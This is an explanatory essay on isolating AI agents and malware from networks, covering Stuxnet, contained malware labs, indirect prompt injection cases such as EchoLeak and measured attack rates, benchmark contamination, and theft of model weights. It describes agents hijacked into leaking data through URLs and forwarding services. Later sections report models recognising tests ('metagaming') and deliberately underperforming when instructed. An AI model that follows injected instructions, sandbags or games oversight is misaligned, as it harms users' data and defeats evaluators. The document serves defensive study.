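Stuxnet, which a Belarusian security firm discovered in June 2010, did not need the internet to reach its target, the industrial equipment that ran uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The computers that controlled this equipment had no outside connection. Most researchers and journalists attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks, and a flaw in Windows let it run as soon as someone opened the stick's folder to look at the files. It could also spread inside the project files that engineers used to program the equipment. Staff and contractors had to carry files in and out to do their jobs, so files regularly crossed the air gap without a network connection.

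Stuxnet's developers tried hard to limit it. The destructive part ran only if it found a particular arrangement of equipment, each infected memory stick was supposed to pass the worm to no more than three computers, and the worm had a date after which it would stop spreading. By the end of September 2010, Symantec still counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran. The equipment check seems to have worked, since the computers outside Iran suffered little direct harm, but the limits on spreading worked less well.

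Symantec traced the Stuxnet infections it studied back to five organisations in Iran, so some of the program's wider spread probably began on the way to the plant at Natanz. A program that has to pass through contractors' computers to reach an isolated one can spread from those computers too. The common account that Stuxnet escaped from Natanz may therefore be only partly right.

### Through an approved connection

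NotPetya arrived on 27 June 2017 through a connection that its victims had approved. The attackers, whom the British and American governments identify as the Russian military, had taken over the update server of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. The program downloaded NotPetya as an automatic update. An allowlist would not have protected any company that had put M.E.Doc's server on it, as a careful administrator might have done to keep the software up to date.

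Once inside a company, NotPetya spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for in March. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could expose many patched ones. It scrambled each machine's files and displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back.

Many of the worst losses were outside Ukraine, at multinational companies whose internal networks connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of the business. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The drug maker Merck and the delivery company TNT Express also suffered heavy losses, and a White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion. These companies had protected their networks from the outside world much better than they had protected their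 offices from one another, the same weakness Cheswick had admitted at AT&T in 1990.

### Running live malware on purpose

Researchers often have to run malware to find out what it does. By the late 2000s, much of it belonged to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that an operator controls over the internet. If researchers give such a program unrestricted internet access, it will send spam or attack other people's computers, but with no connection it can't receive commands and will probably do nothing worth studying.

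In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe a system they had run for six years to get around this. All traffic from the infected machines passes through one gateway, and each machine has its own virtual network, so it can reach another infected machine only if the researchers allow it. The gateway handles each new connection according to instructions from a containment server. It can let the connection through, slow it, drop it, send it to another destination, redirect it to an imitation server inside the laboratory, or change its contents. A separate filter caps the number of connections regardless of these instructions.

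The researchers start by blocking every outside connection. They run the malware and direct all its traffic to a "sink", a simple imitation server that accepts anything but gives no meaningful reply. They use the traffic that arrives there to try to distinguish requests for orders from attacks. They then allow only the requests for orders, as narrowly as they can, and run the program again. For example, they might allow web requests only if the method is GET and the address follows the pattern they have seen. Allowing all web traffic would be too loose, because the same program might also attack websites. They repeat this until the malware can get its orders and no harmful traffic gets out.

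One of GQ's activity reports shows how little of a malicious program's traffic has to reach the internet. A machine infected with Grum, a program that sends spam, made 682 connections to its operator's server, and GQ let them through. The machine also tried to make 144,997 email connections, and GQ sent all of them to an imitation mail server.

Starting from a full block also caught behaviour that the researchers had not expected. In 2008 they were studying Storm, a botnet in which some of the hijacked machines only relayed orders. Published articles often said that these relays did nothing malicious themselves. In June the sink began receiving attempts to transfer files. Someone higher up in the botnet was using the relays to log in to websites with stolen passwords and insert malicious code into their pages. The attempts went to the sink because the researchers had never permitted them,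 whereas a policy based on the published descriptions would have let them through.

### What containment does to the results

The imitation has to be good enough for the malware to keep working. In 2009 the team ran Waledac, another spam program, and found that it stopped when the imitation mail server didn't send the same greeting as Google's real one. So they let it send a single test message to a Gmail server. Waledac identified itself to mail servers with an odd made-up word, and Google recognised it and reported the address. Soon afterwards the team's machines appeared on a public blacklist of spam sources. After that the team stopped allowing even harmless-looking test messages.

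To keep the imitation mail server convincing, the researchers had it contact the real mail server, copy its greeting and pass that on to the malware. This kept the spam inside the laboratory but required a small live connection to the outside. At other times, the imitation server followed the email standard more strictly than the spam programs did, so their exchanges failed before any message was sent. The number of connections looked normal, and the researchers noticed the problem only when they saw how little spam they had collected.

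Some malware also checks whether it is running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used in laboratories, and stops if it is. GQ included a group of physical computers for such cases, each of which took about six minutes to wipe and restore. Malware can also behave differently depending on the type of internet connection, so a laboratory that tests only one type may miss some of what it does. Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues note in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* that Waledac mainly sent spam from computers that shared an internet address through a router, but used computers with their own public address as relays.

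Researchers disagreed about whether the compromise was safe enough. The Botlab researchers, who ran a similar system for studying spam, stopped analysing new programs because even a harmless-looking message to a botnet could cause other hijacked machines to send harmful traffic. Other groups avoided the problem by simulating the whole network, which took a lot of work and gave less realistic results. Kreibich and colleagues were more optimistic. They accepted that an experiment might fail because the malware did not run, but said that with tight containment they could guarantee it would not harm others, as long as they could still tell orders from attacks.

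"Guarantee" seems too strong. The GQ team assumed that malware could not break out of its virtual machine, and acknowledged having no tool to verify that a containment policy worked as intended. The team also checked its own addresses against blacklists, a sensible precaution, but a blacklist can reveal a leak only after it has happened. The claim is more convincing as a statement about priorities, since the team gave up some realism when it conflicted with containment.

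### How common containment was

Rossow and colleagues reviewed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 whose authors had run malware or used records of it running. In three quarters of the papers, the malware had internet access. Containment was relevant to 28 papers, but only 21 percent of those had clearly used it, and for 71 percent the reviewers could not tell. Papers from the most respected conferences did only slightly better.

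This doesn't show that most of the experiments were unsafe, since researchers may have taken precautions and left them out of a short paper. Two of the reviewers, Kreibich and Paxson, had also helped build GQ, so they had reason to think the subject deserved more attention. But readers of those papers could not tell whether the malware had attacked anyone, or how much any precautions had changed its behaviour.

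The reviewers argued that internet access makes malware experiments significantly more realistic, and asked researchers to consider allowing it. They said researchers who do should at least redirect spam and attempts to infect other machines, detect and suppress attacks that flood a target with traffic, and describe these measures when they publish. Ideally, researchers should also watch for failures of their containment and report them.

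## What a connection lets in

The malware in these laboratories accepted commands only from its operator, in a format the operator had chosen, whereas a language model can follow instructions written in ordinary prose by anyone whose text reaches it. An internet connection therefore exposes the model to strangers' instructions. It can also expose the model to people who want to shape its behaviour, to the answers to its own tests, and to descriptions of how those tests work.

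### Why a model can mistake a web page for an order

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads that the model then follows as if it were an instruction. It works because the model receives everything as one sequence of text. In the street-party example, the agent's work goes roughly like this:

1. The surrounding software gives the model the developer's standing instructions, followed by the resident's request.
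2. The model writes a command to open the council's page.
3. The software opens the page and adds its text to the end of the sequence.
4. The model reads the whole sequence and writes its next command.

By the last step, the model has received the resident's request and the council's page in the same way. The software usually marks where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritize the user's request over anything a tool returns. But the markers are also just input, and the model sometimes fails to follow them despite its training.

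Developers can't solve this by training the model to ignore every instruction on a page. The council's page may include instructions for applicants to attach a map and write to a particular office, and the resident wants the agent to do both. An attacker can write harmful instructions in the same helpful tone, so the model has to judge which instructions serve the resident.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of attacking a model through the pages it reads. The researchers showed that a stranger could plant instructions where a model was likely to find them, which they called indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser and followed instructions there that the user could not see. They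 compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code.

An attacker can state just a goal, because the model can work out the steps. An injected instruction can make the agent leak data, but it can also do harm without the agent sending anything, for example by making it summarise a document wrongly. Greshake and colleagues described a worm written in prose, an email that gets an assistant to send copies of it to other people. The Christmas Tree program of 1987 needed a person to run each copy, but an assistant that reads and sends mail on its own would remove that step.

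### How often the attacks succeed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several rounds of figures on attacks against Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude click, type and fill in forms in the user's own browser. *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, from August 2025, describes 123 test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, in which Claude acted without asking for approval. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time. In one, an email posing as a security notice got Claude to delete the user's messages.

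Anthropic then added safeguards, including better standing instructions, a ban on some categories of website, and early classifiers, which are separate programs that look for suspicious content. The attack success rate fell to 11.2 percent. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions in form fields that people can't see, it fell from 35.7 percent to zero. Willison (2025) called 11.2 percent "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such a product was a good idea without completely reliable protection. The figure applies only when somebody is attacking, so ordinary browsing is much safer. But attackers choose when and where to attack, and if one attempt in nine succeeds, they would soon get through.

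Anthropic's later tests used different attacks, so the figures below do not form a single trend.

| Anthropic's browser test | Model | Before added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Claude, pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, an attacker that adapts over 100 attempts in each setting | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards of November 2025) |
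| 2026, stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% (safeguards of 2026) |

In the November test, Anthropic found that its new safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 4.5 by more than 80%. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the best safeguards from November 2025 cut successful attacks by only about 5% when the attacks were stronger. Anthropic had changed the model's settings and the grading between the two tests, but the most likely reason for such a large gap is that the older safeguards mostly recognised attacks their developers already knew.

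The 2026 safeguards have two parts. Probes scan whatever a tool returns and warn the model if the text looks like an attack. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's request and blocks it if they don't match. The classifier should work better against new attacks, since it can block a bad action without recognising the text that caused it. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low severity.

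The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the true rate of successful attacks is *p* and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^129, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 2.3 percent. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of, say, one in 50. It also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers included.

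### Repeated attempts and different settings

Attackers can try more than once. When the security firm Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks, they succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the rate would be about 38 percent with ten attempts and more than 99 percent with 100. The lower observed figures suggest that attacks succeeded fairly quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. On a Gray Swan test of Opus 5, attacks succeeded 2.0 percent of the time with 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

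The setting can matter even more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported results for attempts to take over Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The model was equally capable in both settings, so a developer could not have judged from its capability alone how easily a stranger could take it over.

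OpenAI's figures have also improved. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, states that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent, which means the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent. If that rate held outside the laboratory, an attacker whose page reached 10,000 agents could still expect about 21 successes. The real rate may well be higher or lower. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

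OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red's tests to measure them. A good score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with one attacker's methods. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a university experiment that gives some reason for this concern. The researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, then retrained one copy on the 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on the 4,282 from the other. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The most effective one hijacked the copy trained on more attacks in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

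The larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tried, though they used only 40 tasks and had picked ones where simple attacks already worked. They think the attack tools kept rewording a few tricks, so thousands of attacks taught the model little more than a handful would have. Their own method rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Even with this method, attackers who revised their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10 percent of the tasks.

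Stricter filtering can also keep an agent from finishing its work. In the same study, a detection tool that discarded suspicious documents blocked slightly more attacks under one test, but the agent using it completed the user's task only 16 percent of the time. If the filter discards the council's page, it protects the resident from anything harmful there, but the resident still doesn't have a permit.

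### Tay and learning from the public

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where anyone could talk to it. Microsoft had designed it to sound like a good-natured young American woman. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was posting racially and politically charged messages within hours. Microsoft took it offline within about a day.

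On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On Friday Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized and said the posts did not represent what Microsoft stood for or how it had designed Tay (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

It is unclear how much Tay learned from the public, though people often cite it as a program that learned to be offensive that way. Neowin, a technology news site, pointed out that some of Tay's most hateful posts came from users telling it to repeat what they had said. Repeating a sentence on request requires no learning. eWeek wrote that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating such messages itself, which could mean that it had learned from them, or only that it was responding to the conversation in front of it. The posts alone don't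 show which happened, because a bot can write the same slur whether it has learned it or is only repeating it.

The difference matters because, if Tay did learn, the people who abused it changed what it later said to everyone else. A prompt injection usually affects only the task in which the agent reads it, and an ordinary conversation does not alter a model's weights. But many agents now keep notes from one session to the next. Greshake and colleagues warned that an injection could copy itself into such a memory. The agent would then read it again in later sessions and could be influenced by it even though the model's weights had not changed.

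### When a search finds the test answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to compare models. Researchers usually publish benchmarks so that others can repeat the test. Many are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into the site during an evaluation in July 2026.

An agent with internet access can find published benchmark answers through an ordinary search. Given a hard question, it searches for the question's most distinctive phrases, and the best match may be a copy of the benchmark with the answer next to the question. The agent can then copy the answer, in which case the test measures its searching instead of its reasoning. Researchers call this search-time contamination.

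*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by experts, each agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face for about 3.4 percent of questions. The share was about 1 percent on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and 2 to 4 percent on GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset and gave that instead.

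The agents might have done well on these questions because they were easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent. A later abstract of *Search-Time Data Contamination* omits that number but still reports a drop. If the 15 percent means percentage points, an agent's total score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall by only 3.4 percent of 15 points, or about half a point. Two of OpenAI's models were 2.2 points apart on that exam, so half a point would rarely change a ranking, although it could if two models were very close.

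The half-point estimate is probably too low, because other websites also hold copies. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Some of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from later copies and discussions, although the date filter was imperfect. The problem varies between products. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

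### Later measurements

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaks anywhere on the web, using six medical benchmarks. It distinguished pages that contained only the question from pages that also gave the answer. The main agent tested, Tongyi Deep Research, found explicit answers to about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark that exam-preparation sites have copied widely. It answered more than 90 percent of those questions correctly.

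The study's headline figure, that contamination raises scores by up to 4 percent, is less convincing. It matches a result on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8 percent on all of them and 20.8 percent on those where its searches had not found a site likely to host benchmark material. But it found explicit answers to only three questions, which could have raised its score by two points at most. The rest of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions. On two of the other benchmarks, the same comparison suggests that contamination lowered the score.

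Finding an answer also doesn't mean the agent needed it. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. The agent scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without. In a correction to its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had reached 11 answers in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

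*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) suggests how much material an agent could find online. It describes web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark. For 13.8 percent of them, the top five results contained both a substantial part of the question's wording and the correct answer. The answer alone appeared for 25.3 percent, but a short answer can turn up on a page unrelated to the test.

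### Reading about itself and its tests

An agent's search can also return material about the model it runs on or the test it is taking, such as a developer's report on the model's past behaviour or a paper explaining how testers stage a temptation and score the response. This material could spoil an entire test of conduct, not just individual questions as an answer key does, because an agent that recognises the staged temptation may behave well for that reason. The testers then learn little about what it would do elsewhere.

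OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. When a model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". The Astra system card warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable, partly because of OpenAI's findings about the model's awareness of being tested. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when instructed to, though this doesn't show that it tends to do so unprompted.

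The contamination studies show that an agent can discover during a test which test it is taking. Han and colleagues found agents stating in their reasoning that they had located the benchmark's dataset. There is much less evidence that discovering this changes how an agent behaves, as opposed to what it answers. A direct experiment would give an agent the same test of conduct twice, with and without access to pages that describe the test. Han and colleagues made a similar comparison when they blocked Hugging Face.

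The pages could plausibly affect how a model behaves. Greshake and colleagues noted that retrieved text had already made chatbots hostile without an attacker's involvement. But blocking the pages would not stop a model from learning about tests from its training data or noticing that a scenario looks artificial.

### What an offline web keeps out

An offline copy of the web makes prompt injection harder but does not prevent it, since stored pages can still contain hostile instructions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that attackers can poison even a private collection of documents. But attackers can't change a stored page after seeing an attempt fail, or have a short injection fetch a longer one from their own server. These limits make a real difference because attacks succeed much more often when attackers can keep trying. The operator can also scan the whole collection before any agent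 reads it, although each update may bring in new attacks.

An agent limited to stored pages avoids the kind of exposure Tay had, because nobody outside can talk to it or see its replies. A developer who trains a model on stored pages still trains it on the public's writing, but has time to filter that writing first.

An offline web can still leak test answers, depending on what it contains. Wang and colleagues tested an agent called Valyu, which appeared to search a restricted set of sources such as medical journals. It found no leaked answers to 100 questions from MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams. The leakage rate was 78 percent on PubMedQA, whose questions are based on journal articles. A collection can exclude every copy of a benchmark and still hold the articles its questions came from. Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same isolated collection, so that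 any remaining leaks are at least available to every agent in the comparison.

The operator of an offline web can also leave out pages about the model and its tests, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in training. A simulated web may also show signs that it is simulated, such as sites that look unfinished or news that stops on a particular date. Some malware stopped running when it detected a laboratory's virtual machine, and a model that detects a simulated web might likewise behave differently than it would on the real one.

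## What a connection lets out

An agent that works only from stored web pages cannot send anything to the people who wrote them. An agent with a live connection can, and its requests may include private data, such as a password, that a user supplied for another purpose. An attacker who breaks into a developer's network can also use the network's internet connection to steal a model's weights. The two kinds of leak need different defences, mainly because a password is a few bytes long and a model's weights can fill a terabyte.

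### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives data to a program that somebody else owns. The customer can tell from wrong results that the program did its job badly, but will generally see no sign of a leak if it does the job well and also passes the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

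"A Note on the Confinement Problem", Butler Lampson's 1973 paper, sorts the ways a program can leak data into three groups. The program can write data into storage that another program reads later. It can hide data in a legitimate channel, meaning an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. Or it can use a covert channel, which nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is, which other programs on the same machine can observe. Security researchers now use "covert channel" more broadly, to include hidden uses of storage.

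The simplest solution is to forbid the program from calling any other program, but Lampson thought this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead letting a confined program call another program if the customer trusted the other program not to leak, or if the other program was also confined.

A confined program was also not allowed to keep any information from one call to the next. AI agents that keep notes between sessions break this rule. One could read a bank letter offline, write the account number in its notes, and still have it in a later session with an internet connection.

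Covert channels were the hardest to close. Lecture notes from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that a system could close the other channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert ones seemed to slow it unreasonably. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option for customers who could accept some leakage: limiting how much information a covert channel could carry. Limits on bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second, apply the same idea to model weights.

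Stealing data from an AI agent rarely requires a subtle method. If the agent adds private data to a web address and requests that address, the data leaves through what Lampson called a legitimate channel.

### Three conditions for a leak

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let a stranger steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send data out.

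Suppose the resident applying for the street-party permit lets the agent read a folder of household papers, because the council wants proof of address. The folder also holds a bank letter with an account number. The agent can open any web address, and it reads a stranger's page of street-party tips. The stranger has hidden a prompt injection there, an instruction to find an account number and open the stranger's site with the number added to the web address. If the agent complies, the number appears in the stranger's server log.

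Without access to the folder, the agent may still follow the stranger's instruction, but it has no account number to send. The resident then has to attach the proof of address herself.

The resident could instead keep the folder connected and limit the agent's browsing to the council's pages. The agent could still send the number, but the stranger could no longer tell it to. This works only if strangers can't add text to the council's site, for instance in public comments.

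She could also give the agent a stored copy of the tips and block its live requests to every server except the council's. The agent might still read the injection, find the number and write out the address, but the surrounding software would refuse to open it. Willison also counts a link that the user might click as a way for data to get out, so the software must control what appears in the agent's answer too.

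A similar attack worked on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2025) describes how the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that looked like a technical guide. The instructions led Gemini, the Google model running the tool, to collect passwords and code from the user's files and send them out through a browser.

Developers usually respond to such reports by blocking the route by which data could leave. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products from April 2023 onwards and says that almost all the vendors fixed them promptly, mostly in this way. An email assistant has to read private messages, some of them from strangers, so removing either of the other conditions would defeat its purpose. But a vendor can't do much for users who combine tools from different companies, because the combination may meet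 all three conditions even when each tool is safe alone.

Willison wrote in June 2025 that attackers could "easily" trick an agent that met all three conditions. The best models have since become much harder to trick, although their developers have not shown that the risk is zero. The three conditions also describe only theft by a stranger. A model can send private data to the wrong place by mistake without reading a hostile page, so only limits on its data or its connection would help prevent this.

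### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, documents and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a stranger could steal this material by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the EchoLeak attack started when an employee asked Copilot about something mentioned in an attacker's email, which the employee did not have to open. Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. Its answer included an image whose address contained private data, and when the employee's software automatically loaded the image, it sent the data out.

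The flaw potentially exposed everything Copilot could reach, which Cybersecurity Dive reported could include chat histories, Teams conversations and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations open to the attack, but that there was no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Microsoft also reported no known attacks. However, a victim might not have noticed one. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that the leak would have looked to the employee like a broken link or image.

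Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and announced it on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft also reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of messages from outside. With that restriction, Copilot reads less untrusted content but may miss something relevant.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Sources also disagreed somewhat on how new it was. Reddy and Gujral called it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in commercial use. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen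 products. Aim made the narrower claim that it was the first known attack on an AI agent that required no action by the victim.

A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the tool search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's site. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the data left from the research tool's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have detected the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no public evidence of an attack on real users.

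### The reach of an allowlist

Copilot had an allowlist that should have stopped EchoLeak. The software displaying its answers would load images only from approved sites, which did not include the attacker's server. But the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request. Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack sent its request to this service, which passed it on to the attacker.

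Lampson's rule about calling other programs covers this case. By "trusted", Lampson meant that the customer believed a program would neither leak the data nor help a confined program to leak it. Microsoft had good reason to believe that its own Teams service would not leak data itself, but the service could still help an attacker because it forwarded requests regardless of what the addresses contained.

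A service can also expose data by storing it where strangers can read it. Willison describes an official GitHub tool for AI agents that met all three conditions by itself. It could read public reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes. An allowlist containing only GitHub would not have prevented the leak, because the attacker could collect the data from GitHub.

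An allowlist therefore lets data reach the services named on it, any destination those services will forward data to, and anyone who can read what they store. Operators can narrow this by permitting only particular actions or accounts on a service, but they have to check each service. Checking a list of about seventy domains, like the ready-made one OpenAI offers for Codex, would take a lot of work.

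### How long it takes to steal a model

Attackers want model weights because a copy lets them run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights are also the product of most of the developer's spending on data, research and computing. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* to give developers and policymakers a common way to discuss the risk of theft. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, RAND identified 38 distinct methods of attack and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

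Each level is based on the attackers a developer should be able to resist. SL1 covers amateurs, SL3 covers more advanced criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 covers a state that has made the developer a top target. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, though she noted that this was not public information.

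Weights are easier to protect than most secrets in one respect, which is their size. Companies often keep the size of their largest models secret, but a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each would fill one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. The time needed to copy it out is

time = size / rate

Transferring one terabyte takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. An intruder could complete the faster transfer before anyone had read the first alert, while the slower one would have to go unnoticed for almost four months.

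But a limit on the rate only delays the theft. If nobody is watching, a connection limited to 100 kilobytes per second can still carry more than three terabytes in a year. A limit on the total amount of data sent is stricter. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026).

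*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defences, but attackers can weaken them by compressing the weights. If an attacker could shrink the weights to a quarter of their size and still have a useful model, a 116-day upload would take 29 days.

### Bandwidth limits in practice

Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, among more than 100 security measures. It said the limits restricted the flow of data out of the systems that held its model weights, and that unusual traffic could alert its security staff to a theft. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that an intruder who controlled much of its network would still struggle to remove the weights before being caught. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

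Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called these controls "preliminary" and experimental. They were part of a security standard that was not meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company, or insiders with access to the systems that processed the weights. Anthropic also said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites the company's limits as an example of a strong guarantee, which is more than Anthropic had claimed.

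A low limit also restricts customers, since the model's answers leave through the same connection. If each answer is sent at 200 bytes, or roughly 35 words, per second, a limit of 100 kilobytes per second allows 500 answers at once, far fewer than a popular chatbot needs. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing any information, which would allow about 5,000 answers at once. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so compression helps the defender more than the thief.

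The same researchers tested a stricter limit. A small model tried to solve a problem, then asked a large model ten yes-or-no questions, so the large model sent out only ten bits. On the easier benchmarks, the small model then solved between 23 and 72 percent of the problems that it had failed and the large model had solved. But when it answered its own questions, it still solved between 19 and 67 percent. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the extra attempts, so ten bits are a poor substitute for the large model's full answer.

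*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts rules for the highest of RAND's security levels. The whole network would be air-gapped, and hardware would limit the data leaving an inner section that held the weights. Because the limit is in hardware, it should hold even if an attacker controls the software and nobody detects the theft. Larger amounts of data would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make training one model across several sites infeasible. A person can carry a terabyte in a pocket, so the draft also includes rules on vetting staff and working in pairs.

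### What a bandwidth limit does not protect

The SL5 draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the output the model needs to send. Most other secrets are small enough to go out unnoticed among ordinary traffic. The table gives transfer times for files of different sizes, ignoring network delays.

| | Size | At 1 gigabyte per second | At 100 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 20 bytes | 20 billionths of a second | 0.2 thousandths of a second |
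| Long document, as plain text | 300 kilobytes | 0.3 thousandths of a second | 3 seconds |
| Customer database | 1 gigabyte | 1 second | 2.8 hours |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 17 minutes | 116 days |

A limit that would delay the theft of the weights for months does almost nothing to protect a password. A description of how the developer trained the model might be as short as the document in the table, and could help a rival build a similar model. Rinberg and colleagues warn that their compression methods could also help attackers fit more secrets into the data the limit allows.

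Attackers may not need the weights file. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that someone with ordinary customer access can, over time, work out approximate weights or details of the model's design from its answers. They may also be able to train a new model to imitate those answers, a method called distillation. A bandwidth limit would not stop either method if the answers stayed within it. The developer would have to recognise the pattern of requests and restrict that customer.

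It is safer to keep short secrets where the agent can't read them, as OpenAI does with the sign-in form for ChatGPT's browser. If a password does get out, its owner can change it, but a developer can't disable a stolen copy of the weights.

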